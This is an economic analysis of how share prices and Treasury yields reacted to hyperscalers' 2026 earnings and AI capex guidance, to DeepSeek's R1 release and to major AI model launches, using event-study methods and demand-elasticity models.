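Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon reported third-quarter results between October 21 and October 29, 2026, and their share prices moved a lot afterwards. The four reports contained little news about capex, although many investors took Alphabet's fall of almost 13% in one day as a judgment on AI spending. Amazon kept its plan for 2026, Meta's new range matched what analysts already expected, and Microsoft cut its forecast because of late deliveries. Alphabet's promise to spend more in 2027 was little surprise, since analysts were already forecasting a large rise across the industry.

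| Company and date | Capex news | Revenue, against analysts' forecast | Cloud growth | Shares after hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 21 | 2026 range raised from $130–145 billion to $135–145 billion | $64.6 billion, against $63.3 billion | No comparable business | Up over 5% |
| Microsoft, October 28 | $45.2 billion in the quarter; 2026 forecast cut to about $170 billion | $92.3 billion, against $90.6 billion | 48% | Up about 4% |
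| Alphabet, October 28 | $51.4 billion in the quarter; more in 2027 | $127.6 billion, against $128.0 billion | 103% | Down about 10% |
| Amazon, October 29 | 2026 plan unchanged at about $220 billion | $201.9 billion, against $202.2 billion | 39% | Down about 7% |

### The surprises in the four reports

Share prices should respond only to the part of an announcement that investors did not expect, so each figure has to be compared with a forecast. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the average analyst forecast of Meta's 2026 capex had risen by more than $14 billion since April, to about $140 billion, the midpoint of Meta's new range. The shares rose on revenue, even though a judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in privacy penalties a few hours earlier.

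Microsoft's quarterly capex and Azure growth both surprised investors at the same time. The company had forecast capex of more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Azure revenue grew 48%, while analysts had expected 44.8% (格隆汇, 2026, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*).

Alphabet reported cloud revenue of $30.7 billion, which was $1.9 billion above analysts' published forecast of $28.8 billion. But MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026) cites a Bernstein analyst who said institutional investors were hoping for growth above 115%. That would have meant about $32.5 billion, so the result fell about $1.8 billion short of this unpublished forecast.

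Investors worried about free cash flow at Alphabet and Amazon. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). Its equipment purchases rose by $94.8 billion over the same period (EconoTimes, *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports*, 2026), so its operating cash flow must have grown by about $38 billion. Meta's quarterly free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Fitzgerald's twelve-month total for the four companies is $62 billion, which implies about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together, given Alphabet's $19.7 billion and Amazon's minus $42.4 billion.

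Alphabet's free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter overstates the strain from capex. By Rijo's count, working capital, which includes inventory and unpaid customer bills, used up $17.4 billion of cash after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If it had added $3.8 billion again, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. Inventory has grown from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion since the end of 2025, possibly because Alphabet now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips.

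### Abnormal returns and event windows

An event study separates a company's own news from whatever moved the whole market that day. The abnormal return is

abnormal return = R − (a + b·Rm)

where R is the share's return, Rm is the market's return, a is the share's usual drift and b is its usual sensitivity to the market. Analysts estimate a and b from several months of trading before the event. They then compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary daily variation. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move of 1% could easily be chance and a move of 12% could not.

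AP's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that Alphabet fell 12.6% on October 29 and the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. Setting a to zero and b to one gives an abnormal return of −12.3%. But Alphabet is a large part of the S&P 500, so its fall lowered the index, even though four out of five shares in the index rose that day. If Alphabet made up 6% of the index, the other companies gained about 0.5% on average, and the abnormal return measured against them was −13.1%.

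Amazon's result depends much more on the choice of window. The shares fell 7% in the hours after the report. By the close on October 30 they were down only 1.4%, on a day when the S&P 500 fell 1.8% and the Nasdaq 2.9%, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). The after-hours window therefore shows a large loss, while the one-day window shows Amazon doing slightly better than the market. However, if the AI companies' reports helped to pull the whole market down, subtracting the market's return removes some of the reports' effect.

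After-hours trading is thin, and prices in the first minutes reflect only the written results. Microsoft said in its release that it would give guidance on the conference call. Its shares rose almost 6% at first and were up a little over 3% later that evening, after Amy Hood had given the new capex forecast. An analyst with minute-by-minute prices could measure the reaction to the results before the call and the reaction to guidance during it. But Alphabet and Microsoft reported on the same evening, so the period measured for each company also includes news about the other.

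### Splitting announcements by sign

Central bank announcements pose a similar problem. An unexpected interest rate rise should lower share prices, because investors discount future profits more heavily and expect a weaker economy, but sometimes share prices rise instead. *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* (2020), by the European Central Bank economists Marek Jarociński and Peter Karadi, explains that investors may conclude from the higher rate that the central bank knows the economy is stronger than they had thought.

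Jarociński and Karadi measured interest-rate futures and share prices in half-hour windows around Federal Reserve announcements. They treated each pair of movements as a mixture of a policy shock, m, and an information shock, i:

rate surprise = m + i

share surprise = −a·m + b·i

The method assumes only that a and b (new coefficients here) are positive. Many values of a and b fit the data, so it gives a range of answers. It can also use a cruder rule that assigns each announcement entirely to one shock. The rule picks the policy shock if rates and shares move in opposite directions, and the information shock if they move in the same direction. Output and prices fell after a policy tightening and rose after an information shock that raised rates. Studies that mix the two shocks can therefore underestimate how strongly monetary policy affects output and prices.

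For capex guidance, the change in guidance relative to analysts' forecasts can take the place of the interest rate. But higher guidance has at least three possible causes that shareholders would care about, namely better expected returns (n), higher input costs (c) and spending that investors think will not pay (w):

capex surprise = n + c + w

abnormal return = a·n − b·c − d·w

Capex and the share price are two measurements, so they cannot determine three shocks. A rise in both points to n. If capex rises and the share price falls, the cause could be c, w or both. Other companies' share prices help to separate c from w.

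| What raised the guidance | Company's own shares | Rivals' shares | Suppliers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better expected returns | + | ? | + |
| Higher input costs | − | − | + for makers of the scarce part, 0 or − for others |
| Spending that investors think will not pay | − | − in a race, otherwise about 0 | + |

Higher input costs hurt every company that buys the same parts and benefit only the makers of those parts. Wasteful spending by a company benefits all its suppliers, including construction firms, because the company buys more from them. Rivals lose from it only if the new capacity takes their customers. When better expected returns raise a company's guidance, rivals may gain because the news is good for AI in general, or lose because the company has pulled ahead.

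Companies sometimes disclose how much of their planned spending comes from higher prices. Huamani (2026), in *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, reports that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of Microsoft's original $190 billion plan for 2026. An analyst can subtract such an amount from planned spending before applying the signs.

If a company's shares rise after it raises its capex guidance, the cause could be better expected returns or stronger current demand. The surprise in cloud growth partly controls for demand, so with enough announcements an analyst could test whether shares still respond to higher capex guidance after accounting for that surprise.

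The size of a share-price move matters as well as its direction. If a company spends an extra $10 billion on something worthless, its shareholders lose about $10 billion. A fall in market value much larger than the extra spending means investors have learned something else or changed their minds about spending they already knew of.

### Applying the signs to October

At Meta and Amazon the 2026 capex surprise was about zero, so the method has nothing to classify. Microsoft spent less than expected and its shares rose. Azure's faster growth is a simpler explanation for the rise than relief that the company was spending less on projects investors doubted, which is what the signs alone would suggest. The relief explanation is almost certainly wrong, because suppliers' delays caused the shortfall and Hood said demand still exceeded supply. The method does not fit this case because it assumes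 that companies choose their changes in capex.

The fall in Alphabet's share price was far too large to be a response to new capex alone. It erased about $500 billion of market value, and Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Shareholders would have had to decide overnight that two and a half years of spending at that rate, or a bit more than half of the company's $924 billion of purchase commitments, would be worth nothing. Either is possible, but the earnings release contained a more obvious reason.

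Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second and 19% in the first. Analysts had expected 15%. Rijo found that paid clicks on Google's ads rose 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year. The three-point shortfall in search growth is worth only about $1.7 billion a quarter, but investors may take it as a sign of slower growth for years.

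In a standard valuation formula, a company's value is its yearly profit divided by r − g, the required return minus the long-run growth rate. If r − g is 4 percentage points, a fall of 0.6 points in expected growth lowers the company's value by about 13%. One disappointing quarter in the main business could cause that drop even if investors' view of data centers stayed the same.

AI may be part of the reason that search revenue growth slowed. MarketWatch reports that search queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, but queries in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, earn less than ordinary ones for now. Analysts cited in the article also mention fears that users will move to rival assistants from OpenAI and Meta. If AI is hurting search revenue, news that AI is more useful than expected could lower Alphabet's share price while raising the expected return on AI servers. Because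 AI threatens Alphabet's largest business, the company's share price is a poor measure of what investors expect AI capital to earn.

Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud business became more profitable. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) puts Google Cloud's operating income at $11.1 billion, up from $3.6 billion a year earlier, a rise in profit margin from about 24% to 36%. Some of this increase comes from selling chip systems rather than renting out capacity. Depreciation rose 49% while capex more than doubled, so some of the cost of the new equipment has yet to be deducted from profit. Even so, the cloud results alone gave investors little reason to sell.

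### Suppliers and government bonds

If investors had concluded on October 29 that AI spending would be unprofitable, they should have expected less spending and sold suppliers' shares too. Shares of KLA, which makes equipment for chip factories, rose 5.5% that day, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because KLA had reported strong results.

Suppliers' shares fell on October 30, when Nvidia dropped 4.2% and South Korea's technology-heavy Kospi index lost 3.5%. If investors had thought that Amazon and the others were overspending and would continue to, Nvidia should have gained. Its fall suggests that investors cut their forecasts of future orders. This is the week's best evidence of lower expectations for AI, but Intel also fell 28.6% that day after a weak profit forecast, and investors were worried about high share prices in general.

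AP mentions worries that high interest rates could slow data center construction. The 10-year Treasury yield fell from 4.98% to 4.93%, which does not support high rates as the cause of Friday's fall in share prices. Credit spreads may have moved differently.

Yields also fell on Thursday, from 5.05% to 4.94% according to AP's report that day, though its Friday report gives 4.98% for late Thursday. The Federal Reserve's decision to hold interest rates came on Wednesday afternoon, before the close and the earnings reports, so it falls outside a window that runs from Wednesday's close to Thursday's. Investors had also expected the hold, and market pricing that morning implied a 90.6% chance of it, according to Dow Jones' *Tech Rally Continues, Treasurys Weaken Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). The window does include reports on growth, incomes, inflation and unemployment claims, and a fall in the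 price of oil.

Lower yields normally support share prices, so Alphabet's fall is harder to attribute to interest rates. Thursday's moves also show how fragile a sign rule can be on one day, because one company's search revenue changed the classification. The S&P 500 and bond yields both fell, which looks like bad news about the economy. Without Alphabet, the index would have risen while yields fell, which looks like good news about interest rates.

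### Earlier reactions to capex guidance

Share prices also moved in both directions after spending announcements in the previous two years. In February 2025, Alphabet said it would spend $75 billion that year, far more than analysts expected, and its shares fell about 7%. Its cloud revenue had also missed forecasts. In October 2025, Meta and Amazon both raised their spending plans. Meta's shares fell about 11% and Amazon's rose nearly 10%. Amazon had just reported its fastest cloud growth in almost three years, while Meta had no cloud customers and had taken a large one-off tax charge.

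In January 2026 Meta forecast annual capex of $115–135 billion, up from about $72 billion in 2025, and its shares rose about 10% because advertising revenue was strong. Its shares had fallen sharply after its previous announcement of higher spending, so it is hard to argue that shareholders have a fixed opinion of AI capex.

The clearest contrast is between Alphabet and Microsoft in July 2026. Alphabet beat forecasts for both revenue and earnings but raised its capex plan for the year and warned that short-term profits would suffer. Its shares fell more than 3% after hours, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). Other news is unlikely to have caused the fall, because the results were good. A higher capex plan and a lower share price fit either higher input costs or doubts about the spending, and component prices were rising at the time. A week later, Microsoft left its plans unchanged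 and reported Azure growth of 43%, and its shares rose about 9%.

Older research found a more regular pattern. A 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella examined several hundred capital spending announcements that US companies made between 1975 and 1981. Over two days, industrial companies' shares gained on average a little over 1% relative to the market when the companies raised their planned budgets, and fell somewhat under 2% when they cut them. Shares in regulated utilities barely responded, as theory would predict for companies whose regulators let them earn only about the return investors require.

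Oil companies were the exception, as their shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration and to rise when they announced less. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen used this as evidence that managers with more cash than good projects will spend it on bad ones. Kee Chung, Peter Wright and Charlie Charoenwong (1998) found that the reaction depends mainly on the quality of a company's investment opportunities rather than on its industry. They measured that quality partly with Tobin's q.

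On this evidence, shareholders usually take a larger budget as good news, but they react badly when they suspect that managers are spending for the sake of it. The reactions to hyperscalers' budgets are too few and too mixed to put these companies in either group. Like the oil companies, Meta and Alphabet had a great deal of spare cash for years, from advertising and search respectively, but outside investors now supply part of the money for their capex and can charge more for it if they dislike the plans.

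### What shareholders' reactions reveal about managers

Share-price reactions measure how much shareholders changed their minds but give little evidence of what they believed beforehand. Confirming Amazon's $220 billion spending figure would have no effect on its share price if investors already agreed with Andy Jassy, its chief executive, that the spending was sensible, or if they had decided months earlier that the money was wasted.

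D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Jassy told investors he expects AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to grow 40% in each of the next two years. That would raise its revenue from $46 billion a quarter to about $360 billion a year. AWS would then have to grow 40% a year for three more years to reach his forecast of $1 trillion in five years, but only about 14% a year to reach it in ten. The share price cannot show which of these growth rates investors expect, or even which one Jassy expects.

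Managers' financial decisions can be more informative than their forecasts. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf argued in 1984 that managers avoid selling new shares when they think the market undervalues the company, because new shareholders would get a bargain at the expense of existing ones. Alphabet bought back no stock in the third quarter and raised $41 billion by selling shares and notes, over four times the quarter's cash shortfall. This suggests its managers did not think investors were greatly undervaluing its AI plans before the October fall. It could also mean they wanted cash for the fourth quarter, when meeting the 2026 plan requires another $63–73 billion.

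Managers can also keep spending when shareholders object, particularly where founders hold most of the votes, as at Meta and Alphabet. Three months after its shares fell 11% in October 2025, Meta announced a plan to increase its spending by well over half. Mark Zuckerberg presumably expected higher returns than the investors who sold, or cared more about keeping up with rivals. The fall in the share price shows that some investors disagreed with him, but not which of these reasons made him continue.

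## The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

The news that moved AI share prices in January 2025 came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab affiliated with a hedge fund, rather than from a hyperscaler's earnings report. DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones and reportedly needed far less computing. An efficiency gain of this kind is a supply shock because it lowers the cost of producing a given AI capability. Unlike a fall in chip prices, it may lead companies to want fewer chips, because they need less computing for each task.

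### From the first paper to the sell-off

On December 27, 2024, a month before the market reacted, DeepSeek published a technical report that put the computing cost of training V3, its base model, at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares this with estimates of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

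DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, a public holiday when US exchanges were closed, and four trading days passed before stocks fell sharply. On Sunday, January 26, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On Monday, Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss in US stock market history according to MNI.

| Shares | Change on January 27, 2025 |
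|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX, an index of chip companies | −9.1% |
| Broadcom, Micron, AMD | Down more than 16%, 10% and 6% during the day |
| Dell, Oracle, Super Micro | Down at least 8.7% each |
| Vistra, Constellation (power producers) | Down more than 27% and 19% during the day |
| Alphabet, Microsoft | −4.2%, −2.1% |
| Amazon, Meta | +0.2%, +1.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |

The intraday figures come from The Nightly's *DeepSeek*, those for Dell, Oracle and Super Micro from NBC DFW, and the rest from Taboga. The Milwaukee Independent reported that most US shares rose that day. If Nvidia made up 6.5% of the S&P 500, its fall alone took 1.1 percentage points off the index's return.

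Power producers' shares fell at least as much as Nvidia's, and natural gas futures fell too. These declines fit a belief that data centers would need fewer chips of any make. If investors had only thought Nvidia was losing customers to another chipmaker, they would have had no reason to expect lower electricity demand.

Companies that use AI did better than companies that supply it. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, measured abnormal returns from January 21 to January 28. US companies that had discussed generative AI on their earnings calls gained 1.2% relative to those that had not, which Zhao values at about $200 billion, a third of Nvidia's loss. AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. If investors had decided that AI would be less useful than they had hoped, its users should have lost value as well.

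### Other explanations for the falls

The delay is a problem for an event study, which assumes that prices respond when news arrives. The model, its price and V3's training cost were all public by January 20, so part of what investors learned on the 27th may have been how many others had noticed. The choice of window also matters. Zhao's window includes the January 21 announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Taboga's figures, which compare Friday's close with Monday's, exclude Stargate but also miss any selling earlier in the previous week.

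Trade policy is an unlikely cause of Monday's falls. The Biden administration had announced new limits on exports of AI chips on January 13, and President Trump threatened tariffs on imported chips on the evening of the 27th, after the market had closed. Zhao repeated the analysis with tariff-related words in place of the AI ones and found no significant effect, although that test covers companies that use AI and provides little evidence about Nvidia. High share prices may have made the falls larger. The Nasdaq 100 was trading at 27 times expected earnings, against a three-year average of 24, according to Fortune (2025), and several large technology companies were about to report results.

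A harder problem is that R1 carried two pieces of news. It suggested that AI needed less computing, and it introduced a strong competitor that gave its model away. Another Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, helps to separate the two. Kimi K3 was also close to the frontier, but its prices were nearer to those of American models, so Taboga treats it as news of another competitor without news of cheaper computing. Nvidia fell 4.6%, and all four of the largest hyperscalers fell too, including Amazon and Meta, which had risen in the 2025 sell-off. Subtracting Nvidia's 2026 fall from its 2025 fall leaves about 12 percentage points for the efficiency news. This figure is rough because chip shares were already falling for other reasons in July 2026 and the conflict between the US and Iran had escalated again.

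The size of the efficiency gain was also uncertain, partly because DeepSeek reported most of the cost figures itself. On January 29 OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) found no confirmation of this in the days that followed. If OpenAI was right, DeepSeek's reported costs left out some of the computing that produced its models' capability.

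### When cheaper computing raises spending

Let a be the amount of computing that a task needs and c the price of a unit of computing. If competition passes costs on to customers, a task costs p = a·c. Suppose customers buy

Q = B·p^(−ε)

tasks, where B is the strength of demand and ε is the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. The computing they need is a·Q, so total spending on computing is

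c·a·Q = B·(a·c)^(1−ε)

If a falls to 1/k of its old level, the amount of computing and the spending on it both change by a factor of k^(ε−1), so they rise only if ε is greater than 1. This result is often called the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

Take an industry that spends $100 billion a year on computing and then learns to do each task with a quarter of it.

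| Elasticity | Tasks | Computing used | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as many | Half | $50 billion |
| 1 | 4 times as many | Unchanged | $100 billion |
| 1.5 | 8 times as many | Double | $200 billion |

The effect on capex is larger, because capex pays for changes in the stock of equipment. If 17% of servers wear out each year, companies that suddenly want half as many can stop buying for nearly four years, while companies that want twice as many at once have to buy about seven times their usual amount.

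If cheaper chips instead cut the price of computing c to a quarter of its previous level and the elasticity is 0.5, spending still halves, but customers use twice as much computing. Power producers therefore gain from cheaper chips whenever the elasticity is above zero, but from a more efficient algorithm only when it is above one.

The condition also depends on customers paying less. If AI companies keep the savings instead of cutting prices, use does not grow, and the need for computing falls by the full efficiency gain. OpenAI cut prices twice in the days after R1, but the wider market responded more slowly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that the listed prices of existing models barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release, using weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to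 many models. New models instead lowered the price of a given capability, which fell by about 71% a year between 2024 and 2026.

The Wachter and Wachter model cannot produce the pessimistic case. Its fixed selling price amounts to infinitely elastic demand, so greater efficiency always raises desired capital.

### Estimates of the elasticity

If Nvidia's value moves in proportion to spending on chips, its 17% fall implies that k^(ε−1) = 0.83, where k is the unexpected gain in computing efficiency and ε is the price elasticity of demand for computing. If investors learned that a task needs a quarter of the computing they had expected, ε is 0.87, and if it needs half, ε is 0.73. A 27-fold gain, the gap between R1's price and o1-preview's, gives 0.94. So even a record loss requires demand to be only slightly less than unit-elastic. The same loss could come from investors who expected a fourfold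 gain and put a 78% chance on an elasticity of 0.5 and a 22% chance on 1.5.

Direct estimates also fall on both sides of 1, and none covers AI computing as a whole. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects the closest estimates, which are for cloud computing: 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 for groups of rented machines in a recent study, and about 0.5 in another.

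For AI models, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, find short-run elasticities just above 1 and conclude that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited. Customers who switch to a cheaper seller raise that seller's sales without adding to total use, so the elasticity for the whole market should be lower. Zhang and colleagues estimate about 0.7 for a typical model, with a 95% range for the underlying price coefficient of 0.32 to 1.07. They caution that the figure is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes demand as inelastic overall, although hobbyists and some developers move quickly to cheaper models.

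These are mostly short-run estimates, while the optimistic argument is about the long run. Andy Jassy told analysts in February 2025 that when the cost of something like running AI models falls, companies build things they could not afford before and spend more in total, GeekWire reported. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a company can take a year or more to build a new product around a cheaper model, and estimates based on week-to-week price changes would miss that.

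### Capex after the sell-off

Within two weeks of the sell-off, the four largest hyperscalers had confirmed plans to spend about $325 billion in 2025. *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise* lists planned spending of $105 billion for Amazon (35% more than in 2024), $75 billion for Alphabet (up from $52.5 billion) and $65 billion for Meta (up from $39.2 billion). Microsoft expected to spend more than $80 billion in its financial year to June.

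Half of this guidance is weak evidence of how the companies responded, because Microsoft announced its figure on January 3 and Meta on January 24, before Monday's news. Alphabet and Amazon published theirs in February, after the sell-off, but they had ordered much of the equipment and signed for many of the buildings months earlier.

Existing commitments cannot explain the later spending. In the third quarter of 2025 Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $78 billion, 89% more than a year earlier, and all three raised their forecasts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025). By then they had had nine months to cancel server orders. In the first nine months of 2026 the four companies spent more than $515 billion by Fitzgerald's count, over 50% more than they had planned for all of 2025.

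Investors who sold Nvidia because they expected cheaper models to shrink the market for chips were wrong about the next two years. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, and calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. But the increase is also compatible with inelastic demand. In the spending formula, if the elasticity is 1.5, a 71% fall in the price of a given capability raises spending by 86%. That matches the growth in Nvidia's revenue with no other change in the market. If the elasticity is 0.7, the same price fall cuts spending by 31%, so the strength of demand, B, must have grown 2.7-fold over the year to produce the same revenue growth. Nvidia's revenue is a rough measure of spending on computing, but a better measure would not distinguish between these explanations either.

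B probably did grow a lot. Models became able to do work that earlier ones could not do at any price, especially in programming, which makes up half of the OpenRouter traffic that Zhang and colleagues could classify. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarizes a workshop where economists reported that a new model seldom draws its demand from users of rival developers' models. Much of this growth would probably have happened even if DeepSeek had never released R1.

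Competition between labs could also have kept spending high. A lab that can train its current model for a quarter of the cost may keep the same budget and train a better one, because it expects its rivals to do the same. Spending then stays up even if customers are not very sensitive to price. DeepSeek made this more likely by publishing its methods, which gave every competitor the same opportunity.

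An instrument for price would help to choose between these explanations, and Zhang and colleagues tried to build one from R1's release. They used the price gap between each model and DeepSeek's before the release, because they expected the models that had been much more expensive to face the most pressure to cut prices. The gap was strongly related to later prices, but the relation was also strong in all 26 of the other eight-week periods in their data, and the estimate for the DeepSeek period was middling. The instrument was picking up the lasting difference between expensive and cheap models, so the release can't be used to measure how much more AI customers buy when it gets cheaper.

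## Treasury yields around AI model releases

The share-price falls of January 2025 and October 2026 were hard to interpret because a share price depends on both a company's expected profits and the return investors require. A US Treasury bond pays the same amounts whether or not AI makes money. Its yield depends mainly on how much investors value a dollar in the future relative to a dollar today, which should change if they come to expect a much richer economy. Several economists have therefore used Treasury yields to study what investors believe about AI.

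### Growth, catastrophe and real yields

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first applied this idea to AI in an online post in January 2023, and set it out in full in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who think AI may kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation.

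A simplified form of the standard formula is

y = ρ + x + γg − γ²hσ²/2

Here y is the real yield on a bond that pays out in h years, ρ measures impatience and g is now the expected yearly growth of consumption. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. x is the yearly chance of an outcome after which savings stop mattering, either extinction or an abundance so great that nobody needs savings. Bond yields can't be used to tell the two apart. In the last term, σ is uncertainty about the growth rate, which lowers yields because people save more in case growth disappoints. This effect grows with the bond's maturity because a lower growth rate compounds.

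With ρ at 1%, γ at 2, expected growth at 2%, σ at 0.5 percentage points and no chance of an extreme outcome, the ten-year yield is 1 + 4 − 0.05 = 4.95%. Changing one belief at a time changes the yield as follows.

| Change in beliefs | 10-year yield | 20-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| Expected growth rises from 2% to 3% | +2.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Yearly chance of an extreme outcome rises from 0 to 1% | +1.0 points | +1.0 points |
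| Uncertainty (σ) rises from 0.5 to 1.5 points | −0.4 points | −0.8 points |

Chow and colleagues define growth from transformative AI as more than 30% a year. If investors were certain of such growth, the formula would put real yields above 50%. If they instead saw a 10% chance of it starting immediately, a ten-year bond's payment would be nearly worthless to them in that case and unchanged otherwise, so its yield would rise by only about one percentage point. Inflation risk or government borrowing can move yields by that much. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors do not think such growth is nearly certain, but weak evidence that they give it no chance. In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

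Some data support a link between growth and yields. Chow and colleagues found that higher yields on inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada tended to come before faster GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and the observations are far from independent. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." If growth brings new kinds of goods, for example, a dollar may stay valuable to people who are already rich, giving them less reason to spend early.

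### The July 2026 estimates

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is an event study of changes in Treasury yields around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, possibly because some outsiders had early access to the models.

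Each event window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 trading days after it. The windows total 1,830 trading days in a period of only about 800, so they overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi therefore regress each day's change in yield on 61 indicators, one for each position in the window. If a day falls five days after one release and 20 days before another, both positions can account for its change. The sum of the coefficients is the total change around a typical release, assuming all releases have the same effect.

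Andrews and Farboodi use two main tests to see whether chance could explain the result. The permutation test draws 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and runs the regression on each set. It assumes that labs choose their release dates roughly at random within a year, an assumption that fails if one lab's release prompts another's. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the release dates and shifting the yields forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. It needs 199 trading days of later data, so it leaves out the eight releases after July 7, 2025.

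The paper also splits the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the 15 trading days on either side of each release, the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many maturities. A p-value is the probability of a change in yields at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect.

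| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days | Time shift, 15 days | Time shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where AI seemed closer | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where AI seemed further away | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The result for all releases is fragile, because doubling the smaller permutation p-value to allow for having tried two window lengths gives 0.08. The same correction gives 0.014 for the 17 releases that made AI seem closer, so the evidence for those is much stronger. Yields also tended to fall more when the forecast date moved closer by a larger amount. For ten-year Treasuries, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.50 over the shorter window but only 0.15 over the longer one, which could easily arise by chance.

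The most obvious worry is that other news caused the fall in yields around the 17 releases. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Dropping that date, or any other single date, changes little, although dropping certain sets of two or three removes the statistical significance. At long maturities, the result also holds when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they draw the random dates only from days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

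### How the study changed after 2025

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), covered only 2023 and 2024, used windows of 15 trading days and took simple averages. It found an average fall in yields of more than 0.12 percentage points. Its five labs included DeepSeek, which the main sample now leaves out because its models rarely ranked near the top. Some dates also changed, with the o1 reasoning model moving from its full release in December 2024 to its preview in September, and Grok 1.5 from March 2024 to May.

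Adding the releases of 2025 gave the hypothesis a partial test on new data. For releases that made AI seem closer, the estimates have the same direction in each of the three periods Andrews and Farboodi examine separately, though they are less precise than in the full sample. The conclusions changed more than the estimates did. In 2025 Andrews and Farboodi wrote that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic, and the Marginal Revolution post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" to the question in its title. The 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper concludes that investors may take transformative AI seriously, and that the same fall in yields is consistent with either higher or lower growth expectations.

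### The size of the implied changes in belief

In the formula, the average release corresponds to a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth if γ is 2, or to a fall of 0.098 points in x. Uncertainty seems to explain little, because it would lower distant yields more than nearer ones, and Andrews and Farboodi find no such pattern at maturities between 11 and 20 years.

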